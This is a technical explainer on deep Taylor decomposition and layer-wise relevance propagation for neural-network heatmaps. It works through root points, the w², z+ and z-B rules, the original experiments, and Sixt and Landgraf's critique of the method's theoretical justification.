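Each term in the sum is the relevance of one pixel. It is large if the pixel's value differs from its value in the root image and the score at the root is sensitive to that pixel. The remainder $\varepsilon$ holds the higher-order terms. Montavon and colleagues leave these out of the heatmap because most of them involve several pixels and there is no simple way to divide them among the pixels.

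The heatmap therefore depends on the choice of root. Montavon and colleagues illustrate a good root with a photograph of a building surrounded by trees. The root is the same photograph with the building blurred, so the difference $x - \tilde{x}$ contains only the building, and the trees and sky get no relevance. No formula produces "the same picture without the building", so they use the nearest root as a substitute:

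$$\min_{\xi} \|\xi - x\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(\xi) = 0 \ \text{ and } \ \xi \in \mathcal{X}$$

where $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of permitted images. If $f$ is smooth and any real pixel value is permitted, the gradient at the nearest root points in the same direction as $x - \tilde{x}$, so no pixel gets negative relevance.

The choice of root can change how relevance is divided between inputs. Samek and colleagues mention the product $f = ab$, in which the inputs matter only jointly. At $a = 2$ and $b = 1$, its value is 2. The root (0, 1) has gradient (1, 0), so $a$ gets the whole relevance of 2. The root (2, 0) has gradient (0, 2), so $b$ gets all of it. At the root (0, 0), the gradient is zero, so neither input gets any relevance and the whole value is left in the remainder.

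Two simpler methods, gradient × input and sensitivity analysis, are also expansions of this kind. In a ReLU network without biases, choosing a root just above zero on the line from the origin to the image gives gradient × input. Sensitivity analysis expands the function at a point a tiny step from the image, against the gradient. For the neuron $\max(0, 3a - 2b)$ at (2, 1), whose output is 4, a step of 0.01 times the gradient, taken against it, leads to (1.97, 1.02), where the output is still 3.87. The relevances are the squared derivatives times 0.01, which are 0.09 and 0.04, so almost all of the output remains unexplained.

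In a deep network, even the nearest root is hard to find. The search has to run the network many times and may fail because the problem isn't convex. The root it finds is often of little use, because it can differ imperceptibly from the image. The cat-and-dog photograph that VGG-16 classified as an airliner shows how little a picture has to change for a class to lose nearly all its probability. In such a case, $x - \tilde{x}$ looks like faint noise rather than the object.

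Samek and colleagues add that a deep network has many roots, few of which are meaningful. A root may well be an input that doesn't resemble a real image, and networks behave erratically on such inputs. Gradient × input avoids the search for a root by using a nearly black image, but this root is so far from the photograph that it produces spurious negative relevance. Shattered gradients add noise whichever root is used.

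A single expansion also loses relevance when the function bends between the root and the image. Take $f = \max(0, a) + \max(0, a - 1)$, which is 3 at $a = 2$. Its nearest root is $a = 0$, where the slope on the active side is 1, so the expansion assigns a relevance of 2 to $a$. The missing 1 comes from the second term, which is zero until $a$ exceeds 1.

Expanding the two terms separately recovers it. The first term has its root at 0 and contributes 2, and the second has its root at 1 and contributes 1. Deep Taylor decomposition likewise expands each neuron separately, replacing one difficult expansion of the whole network with many easy ones.

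### Positive and consistent heatmaps

Montavon and colleagues set two requirements for a heatmap. It is conservative if its relevances add up to the score, and positive if none of them is below zero. A heatmap that meets both requirements is consistent:

$$\sum_p R_p(x) = f(x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad R_p(x) \geq 0 \ \text{ for every pixel } p$$

When the score is zero, a consistent heatmap must be zero everywhere, whereas a heatmap that is only conservative could show strong positive and negative areas that cancel out.

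Positivity is a demanding requirement because, as Montavon and colleagues acknowledge, it assumes that the model contains no contradictory evidence. The neuron $\max(0, 3a - 2b)$ violates this assumption, since $b$ lowers its output. A positive heatmap can give $b$ only zero or positive relevance, and positive relevance would have to mean that the output is high partly because $b$ isn't higher.

The definitions also assume that $f$ is never negative. Montavon and colleagues interpret its value as the amount of an object in the image, where zero means the object is absent. Class scores before softmax can be negative, and non-negative relevances can't add up to a negative score.

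Consistency does not guarantee a sensible heatmap either. Montavon and colleagues point out that dividing the score equally among all pixels is consistent, and so is assigning all of it to the first pixel. They rely on the Taylor expansion to give meaningful relevances instead of trying to list every property that would exclude such cases.

### A network with one hidden layer

The derivation starts with a small network, in which a layer of detection neurons feeds a single output that adds up their activations. Let $x_i$ be the inputs and $x_k$ the activations of the detection neurons:

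$$x_k = \max\left(0, \sum_i x_i w_{ik} + b_k\right), \qquad y = \sum_k x_k, \qquad b_k \leq 0$$

The condition on the biases ensures that a root exists. With all inputs at zero, no neuron is active and the output is zero.

The output's relevance is its value, $y$. As a function of the detection neurons, $y$ is a plain sum with a slope of 1 for each neuron. At a root, the activations add up to zero, and since ReLU never produces a negative number, every one of them must be zero. The expansion around this root gives

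$$R_k = 1 \cdot (x_k - 0) = x_k$$

so a pooling neuron passes on its relevance in proportion to the activations below it. Nothing is lost in this step, and no other permitted root exists.

Because $R_k = x_k$ is a known function of the inputs, a second expansion can divide it among them. Each detection neuron has its own root on the boundary where its ReLU switches off. ReLU has no single slope there, so the expansion uses the slope on the active side. *Deep Taylor Decomposition of Neural Networks* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2016), a short summary of the method, places the root inside the active region, at a point where the output is nearly zero. The neuron is linear in that region, so the expansion has no remainder.

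To find a root, start from the input and move in some direction $v$ until the neuron's output reaches zero:

$$\tilde{x}_i = x_i + t v_i, \qquad \sum_i (x_i + t v_i) w_{ik} + b_k = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad t = -\frac{R_k}{\sum_i v_i w_{ik}}$$

The slope for input $i$ is $w_{ik}$, so the input's share of the relevance is

$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = w_{ik}(x_i - \tilde{x}_i) = \frac{v_i w_{ik}}{\sum_{i'} v_{i'} w_{i'k}}\, R_k$$

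The bias no longer appears, and the shares add up to $R_k$ for any search direction, so relevance is conserved. Choosing a relevance rule means choosing a search direction, and Montavon and colleagues base that choice on the values the inputs can take.

### Three input domains, three rules

If the inputs can be any real numbers, nothing restricts the search, and the shortest way to the boundary is along the gradient. The direction is then $v_i = w_{ik}$, which gives the w² rule:

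$$R_i = \sum_k \frac{w_{ik}^2}{\sum_{i'} w_{i'k}^2}\, R_k$$

For the neuron $\max(0, 3a - 2b)$ at (2, 1), the direction is (3, −2) and $\sum_i v_i w_{ik}$ is 9 + 4 = 13. The output must fall from 4 to zero, so $t = -4/13$ and the root is (1.08, 1.62). The relevances are 9/13 × 4 = 2.77 for $a$ and 4/13 × 4 = 1.23 for $b$.

These shares don't depend on the input values, so $a$ gets 69% of this neuron's relevance for every image. Heatmaps still differ between images because different neurons are active and pass on different amounts of relevance.

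Neurons in later layers receive the outputs of ReLUs, which are never negative, but the nearest root may have negative inputs. Take the neuron $\max(0, 3a + b)$ at $a = 0.5$, $b = 2$. Its output is 3.5, and its nearest root is (−0.55, 1.65), where $a$ is negative. The w² rule also assigns 3.15 of the relevance to $a$, although $a$ contributes only 1.5 to the sum.

Finding the nearest non-negative root would require solving an optimisation problem for each neuron. Montavon and colleagues instead choose a direction that is certain to lead to a permitted root. They lower only the inputs with positive weights, moving them all towards zero in proportion to their values, so $v_i = x_i$ for positive weights and 0 for the rest. At the end of this path, only negative contributions and the non-positive bias remain, so the neuron must have switched off somewhere along the way. The result is the z+ rule:

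$$R_i = \sum_k \frac{x_i w_{ik}^+}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'} w_{i'k}^+}\, R_k$$

where $w_{ik}^+$ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. In the example with inputs (2, 1), the direction is (2, 0) and the root is (0.67, 1). Since $b$ has the same value at the root as in the input, it gets no relevance and $a$ gets all 4. This is how the Taylor argument arrives at the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$.

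Pixels have a lower bound $l_i$ and an upper bound $h_i$, such as black and white. The z-B rule, where B stands for the box of permitted values, searches towards the image that suppresses the neuron most. In that image, pixels with positive weights are at their lower bound and pixels with negative weights are at their upper bound. Writing $w_{ik}^-$ for the weight if it is negative and zero otherwise, the rule is

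$$R_i = \sum_k \frac{x_i w_{ik} - l_i w_{ik}^+ - h_i w_{ik}^-}{\sum_{i'} \left(x_{i'} w_{i'k} - l_{i'} w_{i'k}^+ - h_{i'} w_{i'k}^-\right)}\, R_k, \qquad l_i \leq 0 \leq h_i$$

With bounds of 0 and 3, the most suppressing image for the example is (0, 3), and the search direction is (2 − 0, 1 − 3) = (2, −2). The root is (1.2, 1.8), and the relevances are 2.4 and 1.6. Here $b$ gets a positive share because it is darker in the example than in the root image.

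This rule can also assign relevance to a completely black pixel. At $a = 2$ and $b = 0$, the neuron outputs 6, and the z-B rule gives each pixel 3. Gradient × input gives $b$ no relevance, the same problem it had with the picture of a black cat. But if the lower bound is zero, a black pixel with a positive weight still gets no relevance from this neuron, because zero is the pixel value that lowers the neuron's output most.

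For each of the three rules, Montavon and colleagues prove that heatmaps of the one-layer network are consistent. Every numerator is zero or positive, and the shares add up to 1. If all of a neuron's numerators are zero, the neuron is inactive and has no relevance to pass on.

### The same neuron under five rules

LRP-0 and the gamma rule also fit the formula. LRP-0 searches towards the origin, so $v_i = x_i$. The gamma rule multiplies this direction by $1 + \gamma$ for inputs with positive weights. All the roots for the example lie on the line $3a = 2b$, where the neuron switches off:

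| Rule | Direction | Root point | Distance from (2, 1) | Relevance of $a$ | Relevance of $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | (3, −2) | (1.08, 1.62) | 1.11 | 2.77 | 1.23 |
| z-B, bounds 0 and 3 | (2, −2) | (1.2, 1.8) | 1.13 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| z+ | (2, 0) | (0.67, 1) | 1.33 | 4 | 0 |
| Gamma, $\gamma = 1$ | (4, 1) | (0.4, 0.6) | 1.65 | 4.8 | −0.8 |
| LRP-0 | (2, 1) | (0, 0) | 2.24 | 6 | −2 |

The rules disagree about the sign of $b$'s relevance because they use different roots, as the table shows. The relevance is −2 times the difference between $b$ and its value at the root, so it is positive if $b$ is higher at the root than in the input and negative if it is lower. $b$ counts as evidence against the output under LRP-0, which compares it with zero, but as support under z-B, which compares it with a brighter pixel.

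Other rules don't correspond to a permitted root here. The alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$ has its root at (−0.67, −1), where both inputs are negative. The epsilon rule with $\varepsilon = 1$ corresponds to an expansion around (0.4, 0.2), where the neuron still outputs 0.8, the amount of relevance the rule loses.

A permitted root is not enough to justify a rule. Equal division, which gives each input a relevance of 2, has its root at (1.33, 2). This root is within the bounds and 1.20 from the input, closer than the root for the z+ rule. With other weights, though, equal division can lead to a distant or negative root. The advantage of the z+ rule is that it always finds a permitted root, even if that root isn't the nearest.

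The origin is also not a valid root in general, according to *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2022). A neuron with a positive bias is still active at the origin, while one with a negative bias switches off before the input reaches zero, so its slope at the origin is zero. For example, $\max(0, 3a - 2b - 1)$ outputs 3 at (2, 1) and switches off at (0.5, 0.25) on the way to the origin. Expanding at (0.5, 0.25) gives relevances of 4.5 and −1.5, which add up to 3. LRP-0 gives the same values if its denominator leaves out the bias.

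Montavon and colleagues choose the direction from the range of permitted inputs, but a root within this range may look nothing like real data. *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors* (2016) argues for choosing the direction from a model of how the data arise, in which each input combines a signal with distractors. This accounts for which inputs vary together, but it requires finding or assuming such a model, whereas the bounds of a pixel are known.

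### A trained relevance model for deep networks

In the one-layer network, a detection neuron's relevance equals its activation, so its dependence on the inputs is known. In a deeper network, relevance also depends on the layers above. A neuron that detects a vertical stroke, for example, may matter for one image and not for another in which it is equally active. Expanding the relevance first requires writing it as a function of the activations below. Montavon and colleagues call such a function a relevance model and propose two versions.

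The min-max model learns the function from data. Suppose neuron $m$ pools a group of detection neurons. The model predicts its relevance with a small network of the same form as before:

$$\hat{R}_m = \sum_k \max\left(0, \sum_i x_i u_{ik} + a_k\right), \qquad a_k = \min\left(0, \sum_l R_l u_{lk} + d_k\right)$$

The weights $u$ and the constants $d_k$ are new parameters, and the $R_l$ are the relevances of detection neurons in the layer above. The term $a_k$ acts as a bias that is never positive, and it can suppress unit $k$ when the higher layer detects nothing that matches the unit's feature. Training minimises the average squared difference between the predicted relevance $\hat{R}_m$ and the actual relevance $R_m$.

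Since $a_k$ is never positive and depends only weakly on the inputs $x_i$, the three rules for the one-layer network apply to the relevance model, with $u$ in place of the original weights. The heatmap is conservative up to the error of the prediction.

This has two drawbacks. Someone has to train additional models for a network that may already have taken weeks to train. The heatmap also depends on the weights of these models instead of the network's weights in the layer concerned. A relevance model could predict the right total from inputs the network hardly uses, particularly if those inputs usually occur together with the ones the network does use.

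### The constant factor in the training-free model

The training-free model uses the original weights and needs no data. Suppose the z+ rule has already passed relevance down to the pooling neuron $m$ from detection neurons $l$ in the layer above. Taking the activation $x_m$ out of the sum gives

$$R_m = \sum_l \frac{x_m w_{ml}^+}{\sum_{m'} x_{m'} w_{m'l}^+}\, R_l = x_m d_m, \qquad d_m = \sum_l \frac{w_{ml}^+ R_l}{\sum_{m'} x_{m'} w_{m'l}^+}$$

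The pooling neuron's activation is the sum of the activations below it times a ratio $c_m$. For sum-pooling, this ratio is 1. For max-pooling over activations of 4 and 3, it is 4/7. The relevance is therefore

$$R_m = c_m d_m \sum_k x_k = c_m d_m \sum_k \max\left(0, \sum_i x_i w_{ik} + b_k\right)$$

The algebra so far is exact, but the argument for deep networks depends on an approximation. Montavon and colleagues treat $c_m$ and $d_m$ as constants, although both can change when the activations below them change. If they were constant, $R_m$ would be the output of the one-layer network multiplied by a fixed number, so it would have the same root points and the same rules would follow. The z+ rule again produces relevances of the form activation times factor, so the same argument applies to each lower layer in turn, down to the pixels.

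Montavon and colleagues support treating $c_m$ as constant by pointing out that it doesn't change if all the activations in the pool grow by the same percentage or swap places. In a large pool, they argue, independent changes in the activations amount to such swaps. They also argue that the activation $x_m$ affects $d_m$ most directly through the denominator, where it is only one of many terms. If a neuron above has 100 inputs that each contribute 1, a 10% increase in one of them changes the denominator by 0.1%. With only two such inputs, the same increase changes it by 5%.

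In their 2017 tutorial, Montavon and colleagues describe the factor's dependence on the activation as very indirect because two nested sums dilute it. This argument makes it plausible to treat the factor as constant in wide layers, but it doesn't limit the resulting error. The proofs of consistency cover only the one-layer network, and the main dispute about the method is whether the factor is constant enough in deeper ones.

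A small example shows the procedure in a case where the factor is exactly constant. Let the pixels be $a = 2$ and $b = 1$, with bounds of 0 and 3, and let

$$h_1 = \max(0, 3a - 2b) = 4, \qquad h_2 = \max(0, 3b - a) = 1, \qquad y = \max(0, h_1 + 2h_2) = 6$$

The z+ rule gives $h_1$ a relevance of 4 and $h_2$ a relevance of 2, so their factors are 1 and 2. These factors equal the output neuron's weights and stay the same for other activations because the neuron has no bias and no negative weights.

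At the pixels, the z-B rule divides the relevance of $h_1$ into 2.4 for $a$ and 1.6 for $b$, as in the table. The root for $h_2$ is (2.25, 0.75), and the rule divides the relevance of $h_2$ into 0.5 for $a$ and 1.5 for $b$. The totals are 2.9 for $a$ and 3.1 for $b$, which sum to the score of 6. The two neurons have different root images, one brighter in $b$ than the actual image and the other darker, so the heatmap is not based on a single reference image.

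Gradient × input gives 2 and 4, since the score is $a + 4b$ near this image. Using the z+ rule at the pixels as well gives 4 and 2. All three results are conservative and positive, but they differ in which pixel they rank higher. The ranking can therefore depend on the rule for the first layer even when the factor is exact.

### Applying the rules to a real network

With the training-free model, every layer uses the z+ rule except the first, which can use w² or z-B. The calculation for one layer has four steps. Montavon and colleagues write them as

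$$z_k = \sum_i x_i w_{ik}^+, \qquad s_k = \frac{R_k}{z_k}, \qquad c_i = \sum_k w_{ik}^+ s_k, \qquad R_i = x_i c_i$$

For the neuron with inputs (2, 1) and a relevance of 4, these steps give $z = 6$, $s = 2/3$ and $c_a = 2$, so $a$ gets a relevance of 2 × 2 = 4. The first step is a forward pass through a copy of the layer without its negative weights and biases, and the third is a backward pass through that copy. Libraries provide both operations for convolutions, so computing the heatmap takes about as much work as computing a gradient.

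Pooling layers, including max-pooling layers, divide relevance among their inputs in proportion to activation. For activations of 4 and 3, a relevance of 2 is split into about 1.14 and 0.86. The original version of LRP would give all of it to the larger activation. Proportional division avoids abrupt changes in the heatmap, because swapping activations of 4 and 3.99 hardly changes the shares, whereas under the original LRP rule it would move all the relevance from one location to the other.

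Positive biases don't fit the derivation. The neuron $\max(0, 3a - 2b + 3)$ outputs 7 at (2, 1) and still outputs 1 when $a$ is reduced to 0, so the z+ search finds no root. Montavon and colleagues treat a positive bias as an additional input that can receive relevance. In the example, $a$ gets 6/9 of the 7 and the bias gets 3/9, or about 2.3. The bias's share never reaches the pixels, so the heatmap no longer adds up to the score.

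The tutorial recommends training networks with zero or negative biases, sum- or average-pooling and few fully connected layers. Such networks match the theory more closely, but most people want to explain a network that already exists. If they changed its architecture, the heatmaps would explain the rebuilt network instead of the original, which is also the drawback of class activation mapping.

### The original experiments

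The experiments date from 2015 and 2016. The first used the handwritten-digit task, in which a single-output network detects one digit next to a distractor. The images were 28 × 56 pixels, with values from −0.5 for black to 1.5 for white. The network had 400 hidden neurons with non-positive biases and was trained to output 100 if the digit was present and 0 otherwise. It therefore met the conditions of the one-layer derivation exactly.

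Montavon and colleagues compared heatmaps from four methods on this network: sensitivity analysis, a single expansion around a nearby root, and deep Taylor decomposition with the w² rule and with the z-B rule. All four put most of the relevance on the digit to be detected. Sensitivity analysis also marked the empty border of the image. The single expansion was selective but left out parts of the digit. Both deep Taylor rules gave blurred heatmaps. Those from the w² rule were slightly misaligned with the digit, while those from the z-B rule were complete and well aligned.

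They tested conservation by plotting the sum of the pixel relevances against the network's output for many images, and positivity by counting how often each relevance value occurred. The single expansion lost a large part of the relevance, partly because the search accepted any point where the output had fallen below 10% of its original value. Up to a tenth of the output could therefore remain unexplained even without higher-order terms. The deep Taylor heatmaps were conservative and positive, as the proofs require, so the plots confirm that the software worked but add little evidence that the heatmaps are faithful.

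The second experiment used a deeper network for the same task. In this network, the first 400 detection neurons fed 100 pooling neurons in groups of four, and another 400 detection neurons fed the output. Montavon and colleagues used the z+ rule in the top layer and the z-B rule at the pixels. Sensitivity analysis and the single expansion now put some relevance on the distractor, which affected both versions of deep Taylor decomposition less. Heatmaps were nearly conservative with the min-max model and fully conservative with the training-free model.

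The two sets of heatmaps were similar in quality, and Montavon and colleagues concluded that the approximations in the training-free model are also valid in practice. The similarity is weak support for this, because the min-max model learned to predict relevances that the z+ rule had produced in the top layer, so the two versions share their starting point. The network also used sum-pooling, for which $c_m$ is exactly 1, so only the other half of the approximation was in use. Conservation doesn't test the approximation either, because the shares in the z+ and z-B rules add up to 1 whether or not the factor is constant.

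Montavon and colleagues applied the training-free version to photographs using two ImageNet networks, CaffeNet (a close relative of AlexNet) and GoogLeNet. They left both networks unchanged, ignored the normalisation layers in the backward pass and summed the relevances of the three colour channels at each pixel. The preprint shows heatmaps for eight photographs and the journal version for four of these, and both also include a picture of a volcano.

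The heatmaps highlighted a shark's dorsal fin and a cat's head, and largely ignored horizontal lines above the cat's head. In a photograph of two frogs, they highlighted both, while sensitivity analysis favoured one. Relevance lay on both sides of a volcano's outline, which makes sense because an edge needs a light side and a dark side. A close-up showed a regular pattern that differed between the networks because CaffeNet's first filters move across the image in steps of four pixels and GoogLeNet's in steps of two.

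In the images of overlapping sheep and of a scooter in a busy street, much of the relevance fell on the background. Montavon and colleagues attribute this to confusion in the network as well as in the heatmap. That may be right, but we can't tell from the pictures alone whether the network used the street or the heatmap put relevance there by mistake.

GoogLeNet's heatmaps looked sharper than CaffeNet's, but the two sets were very similar. Montavon and colleagues present this similarity as evidence that the method works across architectures. But the heatmaps would also be similar if the rules reproduced the outlines in the photograph and depended little on what each network had learned.

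The supplement to the preprint compares the method with earlier LRP rules. Deep Taylor heatmaps looked much the same in every setting, whereas the best LRP parameters varied between settings. The alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$ worked well for CaffeNet, but gave heatmaps that were too sparse for GoogLeNet and produced a lot of negative relevance on the digits. However, the LRP heatmaps were sharper and tended to show very little relevance in irrelevant parts of the image. Montavon and colleagues left the reason for future work. Their later tutorial recommends the deep Taylor rules by default, and $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ for the hidden layers when heatmaps are too diffuse or negative evidence matters.

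All the results on photographs are visual comparisons of a few examples. Montavon and colleagues refer readers to a separate study for measurements of similar methods. They didn't replace the trained weights with random ones, and they didn't remove the highlighted pixels to see whether the score fell.

They also showed heatmaps for only one class per photograph, so readers can't see how a heatmap changes with the class. CaffeNet and GoogLeNet each compute a thousand class scores, so a heatmap for another class would have taken only one more backward pass.

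## Whether the Taylor argument justifies the rules

A relevance rule can produce good heatmaps even if its derivation is flawed, but people also cite the derivation as a reason to trust the heatmaps. Leon Sixt and Tim Landgraf examine the derivation in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*. They quote a 2022 overview in which Holzinger and colleagues say that the theory behind layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) makes the method trustworthy and robust.

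For a deep network, the derivation relies on three premises:

1. Each root point lies where the first-order expansion is exact.
2. A neuron's relevance is its activation times a factor that stays constant between the input and the root.
3. The range of permitted inputs determines which root to use.

Sixt and Landgraf reject all three. Their objections to the second and third are stronger than their objection to the first.

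### Where an expansion is exact

A ReLU network divides its input space into linear regions, each with a constant gradient. A first-order expansion has no error if the root and the input lie in the same region. If they don't, the slope at the root may differ greatly from the slope at the input, and nothing limits the error. The number of regions can grow exponentially with the network's depth, so the regions can be tiny. Sixt and Landgraf consider this the more general reason why a single expansion of a whole network fails.

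Expanding one neuron at a time was meant to avoid the problem because, as Montavon and colleagues point out, a single neuron is linear wherever it is active. But Sixt and Landgraf argue that expanding layer by layer can't enlarge the region in which a root is valid. Their proof starts at the output, where relevance is the class score and so has the same linear regions as the network. Each lower layer expands a function built from the relevance above it, so its roots must also stay within the boundaries that apply to the layer above.

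This holds if all the neurons in a layer share one root, but deep Taylor decomposition gives each neuron its own. In the earlier example, $\max(0, a) + \max(0, a - 1)$ at $a = 2$, the sum keeps the same gradient only for $a > 1$, while the first term is linear for all $a > 0$. The first term's root at 0 is therefore valid for that term, although it lies outside the sum's linear region, and expanding the two terms separately recovers the whole score of 3. Separate roots therefore help in a network with one hidden layer. Sixt and Landgraf accept this in their description of that case, where they allow any point on the neuron's active side.

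In a deeper network, a neuron's relevance also depends on the layers above, which add boundaries of their own. Let

$$h_1 = \max(0, 3a - 2b), \qquad h_2 = \max(0, b), \qquad y = \max(0, h_1 - h_2)$$

At $a = 2$ and $b = 1$, the hidden neurons output 4 and 1, and the score is 3. The z+ rule ignores negative contributions, so it gives $h_1$ the whole relevance of 3. With pixel values between 0 and 3, the z-B rule uses the root (1.2, 1.8), where $h_1$ outputs 0. But between the input and that root, the score already reaches zero at (1.5, 1.5), and so does the relevance of $h_1$. The expansion is supposed to divide the neuron's relevance, but the root is valid only for its activation.

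### Whether the factor is constant

The training-free version of deep Taylor decomposition avoids this difficulty by treating relevance as activation times a constant. In the example, the constant is 3/4, and the z-B rule splits $h_1$'s relevance of 3 into 1.8 for $a$ and 1.2 for $b$. The true relevance of $h_1$ near this input is $h_1 - h_2 = 3a - 3b$. Expanding that function in the same search direction gives 1.5 to each pixel. The constant leaves out the second way $b$ lowers the score, which is through $h_2$.

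Sixt and Landgraf point out that no factor can be constant for all inputs, because a different image can produce a completely different output. They say it could be constant locally, if the roots stay within one linear region. This is correct when the layers above use LRP-0, because the factor is then the gradient. With the z+ rule, the factor can vary even within a region. In the example, raising $a$ from 2 to 3 switches no neuron on or off, but the factor changes from 3/4 to 6/7.

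An example with two hidden neurons can't disprove the argument that wide layers dilute such changes, but it shows that the error depends on the network.

### Fixed roots and moving roots

Suppose that the premises about validity hold and that each layer's root stays fixed while the input changes slightly. Sixt and Landgraf prove that the method then reduces to the gradient times the distance from the root. Let $a_i$ be the activations of one layer, $\tilde{a}_i$ their fixed root and $R_j$ the relevances in the layer above. The expansion gives

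$$R_i = g_i\,(a_i - \tilde{a}_i), \qquad g_i = \frac{\partial}{\partial a_i}\sum_j R_j$$

At the top, the relevance is the class score, so its derivative is the ordinary gradient. Within a linear region $g_i$ is constant, and the root is fixed, so the derivative of $R_i$ with respect to $a_i$ is just $g_i$. Each layer therefore hands the gradient down unchanged, exactly as backpropagation does. At the pixels, the result is

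$$R_i = \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\,(x_i - \tilde{x}_i)$$

apart from any relevance left over at the root. The roots of the hidden layers have dropped out completely. If the root image is zero everywhere, the formula is gradient × input, which generalises the known result for LRP-0. This undercuts one motive for the method, since Montavon and colleagues wanted something more stable than the gradient.

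The formula again assumes that all the neurons of a layer share one root. In the two-neuron example that introduced the training-free model, pixels $a$ and $b$ got 2.9 and 3.1 from two different roots, and their gradients were 1 and 4. A single root image could produce those values only at $a = -0.9$ and $b = 0.225$, which isn't permitted because a negative pixel would be darker than black. So separate roots can give heatmaps that no permitted single root gives, even if each separate root is fixed.

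Most of the rules use a root that changes with the input. The w² rule takes the nearest point on the neuron's boundary, and the z+ rule lowers each input in proportion to its own value. Sixt and Landgraf show that the change in the root affects the heatmap. Because $\tilde{a}_i$ changes too, the derivative of $a_i - \tilde{a}_i$ is no longer 1, and this derivative affects every layer below.

Take a score $h_1 + h_2$ with $h_1 = \max(0, a)$ and $h_2 = \max(0, b)$, at $a = b = 2$. Put the root at 1 for both hidden neurons and for both pixels. If these roots are fixed, each pixel gets a relevance of 1. Now let the root of $h_1$ move according to

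$$\tilde{h}_1 = 1 + s\,(h_1 - 2)$$

For this image the root is still 1, whatever $s$ is. But the relevance of $h_1$ now has a slope of $1 - s$, so pixel $a$ gets $1 - s$ while $b$ still gets 1. With $s = 0.9$, the relevance of $a$ is 0.1, and with $s = -9$ it is 10. All these roots lie in the correct linear region, so the theory gives no reason to prefer one heatmap to another. Sixt and Landgraf conclude from this that the theory can justify virtually any explanation.

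Replacing ReLU with a smooth function, usually softplus, $\log(1 + e^x)$, would remove the boundaries between regions. But softplus has a different slope at every point, so $g_i$ is no longer constant and its derivative enters the next expansion. Each layer adds another order of differentiation, so a network with 16 layers would need derivatives of order 16. Sixt and Landgraf note that nobody knows how such chains of derivatives behave. Softplus also never reaches zero, so its neurons have no exact root.

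### How far the input range narrows the choice

The example with the moving root uses a freedom that Montavon and colleagues would not grant, because its roots aren't zeros of the relevance and the heatmap doesn't conserve the score. But requiring a true root fixes only the total that each neuron passes on. For a neuron with output $R$ and non-zero weights $w_i$, any shares $r_i$ that add up to $R$ correspond to the root

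$$\tilde{x}_i = x_i - \frac{r_i}{w_i}$$

since moving from the input to this point lowers the neuron's sum by exactly $R$. The range of permitted inputs is therefore the only thing left to rule out unreasonable divisions.

For the neuron $\max(0, 3a - 2b)$ at (2, 1), with pixel values between 0 and 3, the permitted roots run from (0, 0) to (2, 3). The relevance of $a$ can be anything from 6 down to 0, and that of $b$ from −2 up to 4. The pixel range excludes some heatmaps, but it doesn't determine whether $b$ supports the output or counts against it. Hidden activations have no upper limit, so the same neuron in a later layer could give $a$ any relevance up to 6, including large negative values.

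Sixt and Landgraf compare deep Taylor decomposition with Shapley values, a game-theory method that divides a payoff among players by averaging what each player adds over all the orders in which they could join. Four axioms determine Shapley values uniquely. Deep Taylor decomposition does not follow from any comparable set of axioms, and Sixt and Landgraf find that its only justification is a loose appeal to dividing a hard problem into easier ones.

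### Root points in a small random network

To see where the roots fall in practice, Sixt and Landgraf built a network with ten inputs and three layers of ten ReLU neurons. Its weights were random and its biases were zero or negative, as Montavon and colleagues recommend. They drew 1,000 random inputs with an output above 0.1 and explicitly computed the roots for LRP-0, the gamma rule, the w² rule and the z+ rule. They then compared the network's gradient at each root with its gradient at the input. Their relevances matched those from Captum, a standard library, to within $10^{-8}$.

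If every root lay in the input's linear region, the gradients at the root and the input would agree in 100% of cases. With the gamma rule at $\gamma = 1$, they agreed in 38.70%, and none of the four rules reached 100%. The true share of roots in the input's region is probably lower, because two separate regions can have the same gradient and the test didn't check the path between the points. For the gamma rule, the network's output was also exactly the same at the root as at the input in 13.85% of cases, and such a root can't explain the output.

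Sixt and Landgraf defend their use of an untrained network by saying that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. They are right, and their result disproves the claim that the rules always find roots in the input's region. But we can infer little from the percentages about a trained VGG-16, whose weights are far from random. Sixt and Landgraf expect deeper networks to do worse because they have more regions, which is plausible, but they didn't measure it. They also didn't measure how much the heatmap changes when a root falls in the wrong region.

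The test is also too strict for some roots. It compares gradients of the network, so a root can be valid for its own neuron and still fail, as the root at 0 did in the example with two terms. The pseudocode also computes the length of the step to the root from the neuron's relevance, while the formula in the text uses the neuron's activation. If a neuron has an activation of 4 and a relevance of 8, the pseudocode's step is twice as long as the one needed to reach the point where the neuron switches off. Both choices give the same relevances, so we can't tell from the agreement with Captum which roots were tested.

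### What the expansion is still good for

In their 2017 tutorial, Montavon and colleagues wrote that LRP corresponds to a deep Taylor decomposition "in some cases", which is a weaker claim than some people who cite them make. Despite the objections, the derivation is sound for the network with one hidden layer, zero or negative biases and sum-pooling.

The expansion also helps in designing rules. It led to the z-B rule, which can give relevance to black pixels. Rules need to be tested, but a rule can be good without a proof that covers the whole network.

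By 2019, Montavon and colleagues no longer chose rules mainly by the range of inputs. Their overview of LRP from that year recommends LRP-0 near the output, where neurons mix many concepts; the epsilon rule in the middle, to filter out spurious variations; and the gamma rule near the pixels, to spread relevance over whole features. Sixt and Landgraf call these properties vague, and quote the overview's advice to "ask the human what kind of explanation is most understandable". That advice selects for plausible heatmaps rather than faithful ones. The reasoning about layers is more useful than they allow, because someone could test its predictions, but it no longer depends on Taylor's theorem.

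Another response is to estimate the roots from data. Kindermans and colleagues published a method for this, PatternAttribution, in 2018, after analyzing how the deep Taylor rules respond to noise in the input. The user no longer chooses the roots, which partly answers the complaint that they are arbitrary. But a poor model of the data would produce poor roots that satisfy the Taylor argument just as well.

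### Taylor rules in attention layers

The argument has since spread to transformers, the networks behind current language models. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its attention layers let each token collect information from the others:

$$A = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad O = AV$$

The matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$ (queries, keys and values) are computed from the tokens, and $d$ is a fixed size. Each row of $A$ contains the weights with which one token averages the values of all tokens. The rules for ReLU neurons don't cover attention, because it multiplies activations by each other.

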